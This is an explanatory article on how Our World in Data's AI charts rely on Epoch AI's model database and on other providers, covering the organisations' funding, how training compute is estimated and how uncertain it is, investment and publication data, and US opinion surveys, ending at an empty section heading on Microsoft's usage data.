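# How Our World in Data's AI charts use Epoch AI's database and other sources

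## The two organisations and what their partnership consists of

Our World in Data is a free, non-profit website that publishes charts and articles on large global problems such as poverty, disease, climate change and artificial intelligence (AI). Epoch AI is a non-profit research organisation that collects data on AI models and on the chips, data centres and money behind them. Our World in Data uses Epoch AI's database for its figures on the computing work that goes into AI models, their size and who develops them. It relies mostly on other organisations for its charts on investment, research, business adoption and public opinion.

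Our World in Data had about 168,000 page views a day in 2025, and its charts on all subjects drew more than 600 million views on Wikipedia, according to Global Change Data Lab's *Trustees' Annual Report and Financial Statements* (2026). Many people therefore see Epoch AI's estimates under Our World in Data's logo, so the terms on which the two organisations share data, and who pays for it, are worth knowing.

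### Our World in Data

Max Roser, now a professor of practice at the University of Oxford, began working on Our World in Data in 2011 and still edits it, according to his staff profile on the site. Global Change Data Lab, a British charity, owns and publishes the site, and researchers at Oxford contribute the scientific content. The site's mission, according to its *About* page, is to increase understanding of the world's largest problems and drive informed action on them.

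The site has more than 14,000 interactive charts on over 120 topics. Its publisher employed 14 people on average in 2025, though it also bought £1.3 million of professional services. A team of that size cannot gather the world's statistics itself, so it relies on data providers, the organisations that originally collected or estimated the data. Our World in Data's *Frequently asked questions* lists four main sources, all public: international institutions and statistical agencies, specialised institutes and think tanks, academic articles, and governments. Epoch AI fits best among the specialised institutes.

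Edouard Mathieu, Charlie Giattino, Veronika Samborska and Max Roser wrote Our World in Data's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the topic page that gathers the site's AI charts and articles. They say they wrote it because a small group of entrepreneurs and engineers currently decides how the technology develops, and a much wider public ought to take part.

### Epoch AI

Epoch AI began in 2021 as a group of volunteers who gathered information on hundreds of machine learning models, according to Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI*. After a successful paper in March 2022, the group founded an organisation to continue the work. Epoch AI's *2022 impact report* dates the founding to April 2022 and lists a staff of 13 (equal to nine full-time posts) and a first grant of $1.96 million from the American funder Open Philanthropy. Rethink Priorities, a research charity, was the fiscal sponsor, meaning it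 provided a legal and administrative home for the new organisation.

Jaime Sevilla, who was first author on the 2022 paper, directs Epoch AI. The organisation now also writes tests for AI models, evaluates new models, studies the economics of AI and does commissioned work. Its database covers more than 3,700 models, the oldest from the 1950s. Staff copy figures from developers' papers where they can and estimate the rest.

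### The units and the licence

Training a model means adjusting its parameters, a very large set of numbers inside it, until its outputs fit the training data. The number of parameters is the usual measure of a model's size. The arithmetic needed for training is counted in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single operation, such as an addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers, so multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a third takes two FLOP.

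Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model, including the later fine-tuning that adapts it to particular uses. It measures an amount of work, whereas FLOP/s (operations per second) measures the speed of a chip. Training compute excludes the computing needed when people use the trained model.

AlexNet, an image recognition model from 2012, took 470 petaFLOP to train, and a petaFLOP is 10^15 operations. Google's language model PaLM, from 2022, took about 2.5 billion petaFLOP, or 2.5 × 10^24 operations. Roser calculated in Our World in Data's *The brief history of artificial intelligence* (2022) that this is more than five million times as much. Roser's chart uses a logarithmic scale because AlexNet and everything before it would lie flat along the bottom on a linear one. Each grid line stands for 100 times the value of the line below, and steady exponential growth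 appears as a straight line.

The Creative Commons Attribution licence (CC BY) allows anyone to copy, adapt and republish a work, even for profit, as long as they credit its creator. Our World in Data publishes its own charts, articles and code under CC BY, but third-party data on the site stays under its producer's terms. Epoch AI also releases its database under CC BY, so Our World in Data can chart the data without permission, a contract or a fee.

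### From a paper to a regular supply

The 2022 paper was *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, by Jaime Sevilla, Lennart Heim, Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu, Marius Hobbhahn and Pablo Villalobos. In its dataset, training compute doubled roughly every 20 months until about 2010, in line with Moore's Law, the long-run trend in the number of transistors on a chip. After that it doubled about every six months. Over ten years, the slower rate multiplies compute by 64 and the faster one by about a million.

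Our World in Data made a chart from this dataset within the year, and Roser built his December 2022 article around it. The chart has one circle for each AI system, from Theseus, Claude Shannon's maze-solving mechanical mouse of 1950, to PaLM. In an endnote, Roser in effect thanked Sevilla and coauthors for regularly updating and extending their data, and added that Charlie Giattino regularly updated the interactive chart with "the latest data" they made available. The same note links to two related charts, on parameters and the amount of training data.

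Epoch AI wrote in its impact report for 2022 that Our World in Data often asked it for results and data, and was preparing more charts. So the two teams were in direct contact from the first year, and the initiative seems to have come mostly from Our World in Data.

Our World in Data continues to use Epoch AI's database. It most recently fetched the data on 26 November 2026 and expects to update the chart again in January 2027, according to its *Notable AI models*. It credits the data there to Epoch AI, "with major processing by Our World in Data".

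### Is it a partnership?

Neither Our World in Data nor Epoch AI reports a signed agreement, a payment or a joint project with the other in its published account of its finances and partners, although the record has gaps. The word "partnership" suggests at least one of these.

In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Funders* page listed 13 organisations it had worked with, including OpenAI, the EU AI Office and the investment firm Bridgewater, but not Our World in Data. Epoch AI warns that the list may omit engagements worth less than $30,000, so a small paid job could be missing. In its description of itself, Epoch AI names two partners, "among others": the Stanford AI Index (a yearly compilation of AI data) and the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025), Sevilla mentions Our World in Data only as an organisation doing similar work. This is weak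 evidence against a partnership, because the same comparison includes the AI Index, which is a partner.

Our World in Data uses the heading "Oxford partnership" for its tie with Oxford on its *Board of Trustees* page. Its publisher's 2025 accounts divide direct costs into staff, consultants, servers and professional services, with no separate line for buying data. Four people from Our World in Data wrote the AI topic page, and Roser thanks colleagues there in the 2022 article.

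The trustees wrote in their report that during 2025 the charity strengthened its relationships with key data providers and partners by setting up "formal data-sharing agreements". They didn't name any provider. Epoch AI could be one of them, but it is a less likely candidate than an organisation that restricts access, because it already lets anyone reuse its data.

The documented relationship consists of reuse under an open licence and informal contact, which is looser than a partnership in the usual sense. Epoch AI has made no public commitment to Our World in Data to maintain the database or keep its definitions stable. There is also no published arrangement for Our World in Data to check the estimates before charting them. If Epoch AI dropped a field or stopped updating the database, Our World in Data would have to find another source or let the affected charts go out of date.

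### What the supply depends on

Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, has given Epoch AI about $47.8 million since June 2022, some 96% of the donations for which Epoch AI states an amount. Its share of Epoch AI's total income is lower, because that income also includes donations under $70,000, which Epoch AI does not list, and payments from clients, whose amounts it does not publish.

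The latest grant, $22.7 million in October 2026, is by far the largest. It is for general support, so Epoch AI can spend it on any of its work. Earlier that year, Coefficient Giving gave $2.74 million for a public tracker of data centres and $600,000 for computing costs. This funding makes a sudden end to the database unlikely in the near future, but it also means the work could be at risk if one funder changes its mind.

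Coefficient Giving has its own reasons for paying. Good Ventures' *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)* records an earlier grant of $4.1 million, which Open Philanthropy recommended under its focus area of "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence". The grant's stated purpose is research on the trajectory and impact of AI, with no mention of any particular finding, although a sceptical reader could object that steeply rising compute is just what a funder worried about advanced AI would expect to see.

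Epoch AI has also worked for AI companies whose models it tracks. It has evaluated models for Google DeepMind and xAI, run a small pilot for a new benchmark with Anthropic, and done several jobs for OpenAI. Epoch AI often has to estimate a model's training compute itself, and the developer may well care about the estimate because some AI regulation applies only above a threshold of training compute. Epoch AI also invests some of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, as part of a diversified portfolio.

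The best-known case of trouble is FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models. OpenAI commissioned it and was the only AI company with access. During the work, Epoch AI disclosed OpenAI's funding only to contributors who explicitly asked. Sevilla called this a mistake in 2025 and acknowledged that OpenAI's access had reduced confidence in the results for OpenAI's models. Epoch AI now promises to tell all contributors who is paying, to name the funders when it releases a benchmark, and to keep ownership of the benchmarks it develops.

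Epoch AI says that before accepting a partner it considers, among other things, whether it will have full editorial independence over anything publishable. It promises to disclose research sponsorship and data access agreements with industry, and it does not lobby or recommend policies. Outsiders cannot verify most of this, and FrontierMath is a reason for some doubt.

The danger looks smaller for the charts themselves. The work that Epoch AI lists for AI companies consists of benchmarks, evaluations and a joint report, not entries in the model database. Anyone can also download the database and compare an entry with what the developer has published. Funding may have more effect on which models the database covers. Sentinel Bio, a funder of biosecurity work, has paid Epoch AI to track biological AI models, and Epoch AI released the resulting data. A client can therefore make one part of the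 database more complete than others without influencing any estimates.

The two organisations share at least one donor. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gave $300,000 to Our World in Data and $600,000 to Epoch AI in 2024, both for general support. The gift to Our World in Data was about a twentieth of Global Change Data Lab's income that year. Google has also supported both organisations, for unrelated purposes. Its charitable arm paid for work on Our World in Data's tracker of the UN's development goals, and Epoch AI names Google among the companies it has contracts with.

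Our World in Data's largest named funders in 2025, the Gates Foundation (£1.47 million) and the Wellcome Trust (£0.47 million), do not appear on Epoch AI's list. More than £2.2 million of Our World in Data's £4.55 million total income came from unrestricted grants and gifts whose donors the accounts do not identify, so the two organisations may have more funders in common.

Our World in Data (OWID) gives its funders no editorial control. In an online answer to the question *To what degree is the content on OWID decided by OWID*, Mathieu said that restricted grants have only ever specified general outputs, such as more work on COVID-19, and that funders never review the content. Our World in Data was already charting the data in 2022, two years before Tallinn's gifts, which is evidence against the idea that a shared donor brought the two organisations together.

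## Epoch AI's database: records and estimates compiled by hand

Each AI model has one row in Epoch AI's database. Staff decide which models to include, which to mark as notable and how to estimate figures that developers have not published. All these decisions affect Our World in Data's charts.

### How a model gets in

Epoch AI's staff find models through literature reviews, histories of AI, highly cited conference papers and suggestions from outsiders. They also follow the news, the main developers' announcements and the results of benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. Every week, Epoch AI also runs an automated Google search for new models.

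A model must then satisfy three rules, listed in Epoch AI's *Inclusion*: reliable documents must show that it exists and is relevant to machine learning, it must learn, and someone must have trained it. Although the Stochastic Neural Analog Reinforcement Calculator, one of the first neural learning systems, has no paper of its own, the database includes it because other sources confirm that it existed. A historically significant paper on the theory of such systems is excluded because it contains no trained model.

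When a developer releases several sizes of the same model, Epoch AI prefers the one that used the most compute. This pushes the dots on the charts upwards a little.

Epoch AI's reviewers checked the database fairly lightly in early 2024. According to the *Epoch Database Guide*, they made sure that values were not blatantly wrong and spot-checked the work of new contributors, but did not have to redo every calculation. The reasoning behind an estimate is normally in a notes field beside it. In the 2022 paper on compute trends, Sevilla and colleagues mentioned that they had received few corrections since making their data public. This could be because the data were good or because few people had checked them.

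### What makes a model notable

Our World in Data's chart of training compute shows notable models, the subset that Epoch AI recommends for data analysis on its *Downloads* page. A model needs to meet only one of these criteria:

- more than 5,000 citations
- a training cost above $1 million (in 2023 dollars) or at least 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater
- more than one million monthly active users
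- state-of-the-art performance
- historical significance
- similar importance, in the judgement of Epoch AI's staff

A model counts as "state of the art" if there is good reason to believe it was the best of its time at a task of genuine interest. The usual evidence is a top score on a recognised benchmark. Epoch AI recognises a benchmark if it has 100 citations, ten submissions from at least three research groups, or a paper at a reputable peer-reviewed venue. Staff can also accept other evidence. For instance, they count the weather model GraphCast because its developers compared it with other models on a weather database that is not itself a benchmark.

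Historical significance covers models, such as many early neural networks, that did worse than rival methods but influenced later work. The last criterion is the most open-ended. Epoch AI's example is a model that is unusually cheap for its performance on an important task, even though other models perform better.

Epoch AI's documentation sets the citation threshold at 5,000, but the Epoch AI page that presents the database gives 1,000. The 2022 paper and the 2024 guide also give 1,000, so 5,000 is probably the newer rule. The difference matters most for academic work, which rarely qualifies through cost or number of users. Epoch AI's definition of "frontier model" also varies. On the Downloads page, it means the top five models by training compute at the time of release, while in Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) it means the top ten.

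Once the most expensive model costs more than $100 million, the cost threshold becomes 1% of that model's cost and rises as the highest cost rises. Training costs are growing 3.5 times a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. At that pace, a $1 million threshold would reach about $12 million in two years, and a $5 million model that would once have qualified on cost would have to meet another criterion. Our World in Data's summary of the criteria mentions only the $1 million threshold.

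Citations take years to build up, so a model can become notable long after its release. Epoch AI's *Database updates* describes a monthly refresh of the citation counts. Models from 2020 onwards had not had enough time to gather citations, so Sevilla and coauthors chose them by what they called a subjective selection.

### Where the compute figures come from

When a developer has not published a model's training compute, Epoch AI's staff usually estimate it from a count of operations or from the hardware. Our World in Data's chart can colour the dots by whether the developer reported the figure or Epoch AI estimated it.

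The counting method estimates training compute from the size of the model and the amount of training data. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much, or 4 FLOP. The total is therefore about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token in the dataset, multiplied by the number of times the training goes through the data.

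Llama 2-70B, a language model that Meta released in July 2023, has 70 billion parameters, and Meta trained it once on 2 trillion tokens. Counting therefore gives:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP

The hardware method multiplies the speed of the chips by the time they ran. Meta disclosed 1,720,320 hours of chip time for this model, on Nvidia A100 chips with a top speed of 311.84 × 10^12 FLOP per second. Chips in a large training run never reach their top speed, because they spend part of the time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. The share they do achieve is the utilisation, and the entry in Epoch AI's *Records* puts it at 40%. With 3,600 seconds in an hour, the result is:

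(311.84 × 10^12) × 1,720,320 × 3,600 × 0.40 ≈ 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP

The two results differ by about 9%, which is very close for methods that share almost no inputs. But Llama 2-70B is one of the best-documented recent models, and the hardware result depends heavily on utilisation. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives a typical utilisation of 30% to 50% for large training runs, which would put Llama 2-70B between 5.8 and 9.7 × 10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI therefore prefers counting when it has enough information.

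Early entries needed more guesswork. For the original dataset, the team often assumed a utilisation of 10% and often guessed the type of chip from the year a paper was published, according to Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022), a web summary of the research. If the true utilisation was 30%, an estimate that assumed 10% would be a third of the correct figure.

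Counting can also go wrong, because some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. LongCat-2.0, a language model from June 2026, has 1.6 trillion parameters and 35 trillion tokens of training data. The simple formula would give 3.4 × 10^26 FLOP. Our World in Data's *data-diff* (2026), a log of changes between two versions of its data, lists about 1.0 × 10^25, or 33 times less. That matches the formula if only 48 billion parameters are active for each token. A reader who multiplies the parameters on one chart by the training data on another can therefore greatly overestimate compute.

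Epoch AI has two other methods for estimating training compute when little information about a model has been published. If it knows what the training cost, it can work out how much chip time the money would have bought. If it knows even less, it can use benchmark scores. Staff fit a curve of score against compute for each benchmark, using models with known compute, and read off the compute that would match the unknown model's scores. They used this method when looking for language models above 10^25 FLOP whose developers had given too little information for a direct estimate.

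The benchmark method assumes that the model being estimated turns compute into performance about as efficiently as the models used to fit the curve. If a developer's better training methods produced the same score with less compute, the estimate would be too high. Epoch AI reduces this problem by fitting the curve to models of similar efficiency. It also warns against using these estimates to study how compute affects benchmark scores, since that would be circular.

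All the figures leave out some computing. Developers often train a model several times to find good settings, but many papers omit these trial runs, so the 2022 dataset counts only the final run. Epoch AI also doesn't adjust for precision, so a rough operation on short numbers counts as much as an exact one on long numbers, although chips can do the rough ones faster.

### How far off an estimate may be

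Epoch AI gives most entries one of three confidence ratings. According to its *Changelog*, each rating has stood for a 90% interval since June 2024, a range that should contain the true value nine times out of ten.

| Rating | True value should lie within | Typical basis |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 times, up or down | Technical details from the developer |
| Likely | 10 times | A detailed leak, or an engineer's remarks on a podcast |
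| Speculative | about 31 times | Comparison with similar models, or secondhand reports |

Staff assign the ratings by judging which inputs are uncertain and by how much. An estimate is still rated "Confident" if only the utilisation is unknown. The rating can be lower if developers do not report the number format. For MedBERT, a medical language model trained for a week on one chip, the unreported format could change the estimate by a factor of four.

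A single rating covers training compute, parameters and training data size, and it reflects the least certain of the three. A model with an exact parameter count can therefore be labeled "Speculative" because its compute figure is uncertain.

These ranges are wide for some famous models. Epoch AI calls its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4 speculative because it relies on secondhand reports about the hardware and the length of training. The central figure, which appears as a single dot on a logarithmic chart, is 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Dividing and multiplying it by 31 gives a range from 6 × 10^23 to 6 × 10^26, and the bottom of that range is below the estimate for Llama 2-70B.

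### What is missing

In November 2026 the database had 3,731 models. Epoch AI had marked 1,128 of them (30%) as notable. The database had a training compute figure for 1,429 models (38%), a parameter count for 2,377 (64%) and a training cost for 225 (6%).

Epoch AI publishes these shares only for the database as a whole. The share of notable models with a compute figure is probably higher than 38%, because Epoch AI has documented them for longer. Its documentation covered only notable models until July 2025. Readers can calculate the exact share from the file of notable models.

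Developers are disclosing less about their newest models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish parameter counts, training data sizes or training times for several of their largest models, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI). Epoch AI needs these figures for its two main methods. The report also warns that recent comparisons of American and Chinese training compute are not fully substantiated, because the American developers have not reported theirs.

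Our World in Data's update of 30 August 2026 added three notable models, two of which, MiniMax-M3 and a large Qwen3.8 model, had no compute figure. Epoch AI often adds an entry before estimating its compute, so some missing figures are filled in later, though others may never be.

The missing models tend to be large, because secrecy is most common among the companies that train the largest ones. This affects the parameter chart most. Stanford HAI found that reported parameter counts had stayed near one trillion for three years, and judged that this probably understates the real growth. The compute chart is more complete because Epoch AI can estimate compute without the developer's help, but it also has few data points for the largest training runs. In a summary of its work available in September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, as the largest known training run,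 at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That listing may be out of date, since the summary's count of models is out of date.

Epoch AI has also projected that around 30 models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 if past trends continued. If the charts show far fewer by then, readers will not be able to tell from them whether growth slowed or developers stopped disclosing information about their models.

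Coverage also varies by subject and period. In June 2026 the database had 1,801 language models and 536 vision models from 2018 onwards, which Epoch AI considers its most thorough coverage. Fields such as audio generation are probably covered less well. Only 215 models date from before 2010. Staff found those mainly in textbooks and reviews, not through a systematic search, and models outside deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers) are particularly scarce.

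Epoch AI aims to add major releases to its database within days, or two weeks at most, but less prominent models can take months. MiniMax-M3 came out on 1 June 2026 and LongCat-2.0 on 29 June, yet both reached Our World in Data's charts only in the second half of August.

These gaps may widen, because Epoch AI (2026) planned to concentrate on the leading AI developers in 2026, "with less intense focus on non-frontier AI development". This is a sensible use of a small staff, but any future fall in the number of smaller or academic models will be harder to interpret.

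### Which readings of the charts hold up

The long-run growth of training compute is the most reliable finding, including the change around 2010 from doubling every 20 months to doubling every six. Sevilla and colleagues expected most of their estimates to be right within a factor of two, so they multiplied each one by a random number between a half and two, drew a new sample of models, fitted the trend again, and repeated this 1,000 times. The doubling time ranged from 17 to 29 months for the years before 2010, and from 5.0 to 6.2 months for 2010 to 2022. These ranges are far apart, so estimation error does not explain the acceleration, although the slower rate is based on only 19 models.

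Adding many more estimates has barely changed the result. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models grows by 4-5x per year* put growth from 2010 to May 2024 at 4.1 times a year, with a 90% interval of 3.7 to 4.6, after tripling the number of compute estimates. Our World in Data's trend line showed 4.3 times a year in August 2026, which means doubling every 5.7 months. Each new dataset contains the old one, so these figures are not independent confirmations.

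The random errors in the 2022 test partly cancel out. An error that affected all recent models in the same direction would be worse, for example if staff consistently overestimated models whose developers disclose little. Our World in Data's trend line rises about 33-billion-fold between January 2010 and August 2026. If the end of the line were three times too high, the true growth would be 4.0 times a year instead of 4.3, and the doubling time would be 6.0 months instead of 5.7. Even if it were 31 times too high, the doubling time would only lengthen to 6.7 months.

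For the same reason, errors in the estimates matter little when comparing distant dots. Our World in Data has pointed out, in a text that Human Progress reposted, that Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra used 100 million times as much training compute as AlexNet, from 11 years earlier. If the Gemini figure were 31 times too high, the ratio would still be about three million. But errors can reverse the order of dots that are close together. If one model's estimate is twice another's and both are rated "Confident", the model with the lower estimate could easily have used more compute.

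Growth estimates for short periods are also unreliable. For February 2022 to May 2024, Epoch AI estimated growth of 4.4 times a year, but with an interval from 1.5 to 11.8, so a two-year slowdown or surge on a chart is weak evidence of a change in the trend. An older analysis had a similar problem. In 2018, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI found a doubling time of 3.4 months from 15 systems released since 2012. Sevilla and coauthors got 3.7 months for nearly the same years with twice as many models, and 5.7 months when they extended the period to 2022.

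The trend also depends on which models are included. The training compute of notable language models grew 9.5 times a year between June 2017 and May 2024, partly because they started small and caught up with the rest of the field. For frontier language models since 2020, Epoch AI puts the growth at 5 times a year. Our World in Data's trend line is a poor guide to what the largest developers are doing, because it describes the middle of the notable models. In August 2026 it stood at about 5.6 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a ninetieth of the Grok 4 estimate.

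Yearly counts of notable models are much weaker evidence. Using a copy of the database from 12 February 2026, Stanford HAI counted 98 for 2024 and 95 for 2025, and reported a decline. Three late additions for 2025 would erase the difference, and Epoch AI may take months to add a lesser model, which may then take years to reach 5,000 citations. Stanford HAI's report describes the dataset as "not a census" and warns that counts for past years can change. In Our World in Data's August update, the number of notable industry models for 2026 rose from 56 to 58 in 11 days.

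Industry's share of notable models also depends on the criteria. Companies produced 87 (92%) of the 95 models in 2025, universities produced one, and collaborations and other groups produced the rest. Companies can spend millions on training a model and attract a million monthly users, but almost no universities can. The citation criterion suits universities better, but models take the longest to meet it. Industry's share will therefore probably fall as Epoch AI fills in the year. It is unlikely to fall very far, because universities would match companies only if Epoch AI had overlooked 86 notable academic models.

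## Investment figures, publication counts, surveys and usage data from other providers

For AI charts that do not use Epoch AI's database, Our World in Data uses data from a handful of other providers. Stanford's AI Index and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, compile records of business deals, research papers and patents. Polling organisations survey samples of people. Microsoft estimates how many people use generative AI (tools that produce text, images or code) from data its software collects.

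| Subject of the chart | Provider | Latest data |
|---|---|---|
| Private investment in AI | Quid, a data firm, through the AI Index | 2025 |
| Funding for private AI companies | CSET | 2025 |
| Share of adults using generative AI | Microsoft | January to March 2026 |
| Workers' worries about automation | YouGov | January 2026 |
| Americans' overall view of AI | Five US survey organisations | October 2026 |

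The CSET entry describes the chart as of May 2026, when Our World in Data expected to update it in October. YouGov's next release was due around the middle of the year. The AI Index also supplies data for a narrower funding chart, Our World in Data's *External funding for privately held generative AI companies* (2026). In September 2025, Our World in Data listed further charts on AI patents and AI conference attendance.

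### What counts as investment in AI

Quid's software searches news, blogs, company records and patent databases for information on more than 8 million companies, according to Our World in Data. CSET takes its company and deal data from Crunchbase, a commercial database of companies and their funding. Both providers identify AI companies by keywords and industry tags. This method can include firms that merely advertise their use of AI and miss firms that rely on AI but describe their business in other terms. If more companies now put "AI" in their descriptions, part of the rise in the charts reflects that change in wording.

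Both charts count money that outside investors put into privately held companies. For CSET's data, Our World in Data's *External funding for privately held AI companies* (2026) specifies that only purchases of shares count, not grants, loans or crowdfunding. Money Microsoft spent on shares in a private AI company would count, but money it spent on its own researchers or data centres would not. The charts therefore leave out much of what the largest companies spend on AI, as well as government funding.

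Each deal counts toward the country where the company receiving the money has its headquarters. A high figure for the United States means that American companies received a lot of money, some of it possibly from abroad.

### Why the CSET and Quid figures differ

In September 2025 both charts were called "Annual private investment in artificial intelligence", and only the provider's name distinguished them, although they follow different rules.

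| Rule | Quid, through the AI Index | CSET |
|---|---|---|
| Years | 2013–2025 | 2016–2025 |
| Minimum size | Company raised more than $1.5 million | None stated |
| Mergers and acquisitions | Not mentioned | Included |
| Undisclosed amounts | No estimates mentioned | Estimated from similar deals |
| Places | US, China, Europe, world | Countries, regions, world |

For 2025, Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) gives private investment of $285.88 billion in the United States, $20.92 billion in Europe and $12.41 billion in China. Our World in Data converts both this series and CSET's to 2021 dollars, so the published figures need to be adjusted for inflation before they are compared with CSET's on the chart. US consumer prices rose by roughly 19% between 2021 and 2025, which reduces the US figure to about $240 billion. Without this adjustment, the comparison would be off by more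 than $40 billion.

Mergers and acquisitions could account for much of the real gap. When a buyer takes over a private AI company for $10 billion, CSET's total can rise by that amount. Calling such a deal "funding" is slightly misleading, because most of the money may go to the previous owners and not to research or staff.

CSET also estimates the value of undisclosed deals, which are typically around 40% of the total. An earlier version of the chart, Our World in Data's *Annual private investment in artificial intelligence (estimated)* (2025), explains that the estimate is the median value of similar transactions. Suppose five similar deals were worth $1 million, $2 million, $3 million, $10 million and $84 million. The median is $3 million, but the average is $20 million. Using the median makes sense if the deals companies don't disclose are mainly small. If a few of them are very large,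 CSET's total will be too low.

By contrast, the minimum size in Our World in Data's *Private investment in AI by region* (2026) hardly affects the totals. Even a thousand excluded companies could together have raised at most $1.5 billion, about 0.5% of the US figure for 2025.

All these rules tend to make CSET's total higher than Quid's for the same country and year. If CSET's total is lower, the more likely explanations are that Crunchbase lacks some deals, that the two providers disagree about whether a large company is an AI company, or that they collected their data at different times. The collection date matters because Quid keeps adding companies to its database, which can raise its totals for past years, and because CSET's data for recent years is incomplete at first. A disagreement over one company can change a total a lot, since a few very large deals can cause big swings from year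 to year, as Our World in Data warned in another version of the CSET page.

The world totals are also hard to compare. Our World in Data adds up CSET's figures for individual countries, and in October 2025 the countries without figures included the United Arab Emirates, Qatar, Vietnam and Nigeria. It does not show a total for Africa because CSET covers too few African countries.

Even a perfect count of private deals would be a poor way to compare national AI efforts. The AI Index's figure for private investment in the United States is 23 times its figure for China, but Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) warns that private investment probably understates China's total AI spending because China also has state-backed investment funds, called guidance funds.

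### What the inflation adjustment does

Our World in Data adjusts AI investment for inflation with the US Consumer Price Index, which tracks what households pay for goods and services. Roser explains why in an endnote to Our World in Data's *Artificial intelligence has advanced despite having few resources dedicated to its development*. An index of what AI companies buy would be better, but no comprehensive one exists. The consumer index at least measures opportunity cost, meaning what else the same money could have bought.

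The adjusted figures therefore do not measure how much computing or research the money paid for. If investment doubled while the price of computing halved, the money could buy four times as much computing, but the chart would show only a doubling. The investment charts probably underestimate the growth of AI companies' resources wherever computing makes up a large share of costs.

### Publications and patents

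The CSET dataset behind the funding chart also includes counts of research articles and patents. CSET selects the AI-related articles from a collection of more than 270 million scholarly works. It counts an article once for each country where at least one author has an affiliation, so a paper by researchers at American and Chinese institutions counts for both countries, and the national counts add up to more than the number of papers.

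The AI Index makes its own count, and Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2025) describes the method. The team starts with English-language papers that OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, places in computer science. An automated classifier then compares each paper's title and abstract with a structured list of 15,000 research topics, matching both exact terms and words with related meanings. It removes outliers before assigning topics.

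By this method, the number of AI papers grew from about 102,000 in 2013 to more than 242,000 in 2023, and AI's share of computer science papers rose from 21.6% to 41.8%. Small classification errors can't explain such large long-run growth. The counts are probably too low, though, because a biologist who uses AI may publish outside computer science, and the method excludes papers in Chinese and other non-English languages.

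National shares are less certain because 20.7% of the papers in 2023 had no known country. China had 23.2%, and India and the United States had 9.2% each. If the unknown papers were distributed like the rest, China's share would be about 29%, but missing affiliations could be more common in some countries' journals than in others. The unknown papers could easily put either India or the United States ahead of the other.

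CSET's patent data count families of related patent documents, including both applications and granted patents. CSET assigns them to the country of filing, whatever the inventor's nationality, so an American company that files in China can add to the Chinese count. According to the AI Index, AI patents grew from 3,833 in 2010 to 122,511 in 2023, with China accounting for 69.7% of grants, but patent counts don't measure the quality of the inventions.

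CSET warns that its recent counts are incomplete, especially for patents, so a fall at the right-hand end of a chart is weak evidence of a real decline. CSET also changed some of its patent sources between the 2025 and 2026 versions, so readers should not combine figures from the two into one series.

### What the opinion charts measure

YouGov, a British polling firm, regularly asks working American adults how worried they are that automation could take over their work within their lifetime. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* (2026) charts the responses from 14 January 2021 to 7 January 2026. A second chart of YouGov data tracks whether Americans expect robots to ever surpass human intelligence. Most surveys on AI measure opinion at only one point in time.

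The jobs chart can show whether stated worry is rising among people who have work, but not how many jobs are at risk. It also misses people who lose a job to automation and do not find another, because YouGov questions only people who have work. YouGov draws its respondents from a panel that anyone can join, then weights the answers to resemble the population. If the weighted results consistently overstate worry by a few points, the level on the chart will be too high, though the trend can still be right.

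In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 US adults how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made them feel. Of the three options, 9% chose "more excited than concerned", 52% chose "more concerned than excited" and 37% chose "equally concerned and excited". Pew varied the order of the first two options so that neither gained from always coming first.

The margin of error is 1.8 percentage points at the 95% confidence level. A simple random sample of that size would have a margin of about 1.7 points, so weighting and recruitment reduced Pew's precision only slightly. The share of respondents who were more concerned rose from 50% in 2025 to 52% in 2026. If the 2025 survey was about equally precise, the margin of error for the change is about 2.5 points, so public concern may not have changed.

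The longer trend is clearer, with concerned people outnumbering excited people by about two to one in 2021 and by more than five to one in 2026. However, the wording has changed since 2021, when the question began with a short definition and referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs". Pew treats the results as one trend, though the new wording could explain part of the shift in opinion.

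A survey's wording is less of a concern if other surveys get the same result with different questions. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*, compared Pew's results with those of Gallup, Quinnipiac University, the Annenberg Public Policy Center and Ipsos. The surveys ran between March and October 2026 and had 1,320 to 3,488 respondents each. Quinnipiac called random telephone numbers, while the others used online panels recruited at random, mostly by post.

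All five surveys found more negative than positive views, but the size of the gap depended on the question. Quinnipiac found that 55% expected AI to do more harm than good and 34% expected more good than harm. Only 9% gave the positive answer in Pew's and Gallup's surveys, which both offered a middle answer that many people chose. The surveys are therefore good evidence that negative views outnumber positive ones, but poor evidence of what percentage of Americans like AI.

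Roser left out polls based on panels that anyone can join, because they can be badly biased. One such poll found that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew asked the same question, it found 3%. This standard would also have excluded the two YouGov charts from the comparison.

Roser overstates one survey result. In September 2026, Quinnipiac asked people how concerned they were that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival". Of those asked, 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned, and Roser concludes that most Americans believe there is such a risk. But a person can be somewhat concerned about something they consider very unlikely. The question also mentions only the threat, which may encourage people to express concern.

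### Microsoft's estimate of AI use

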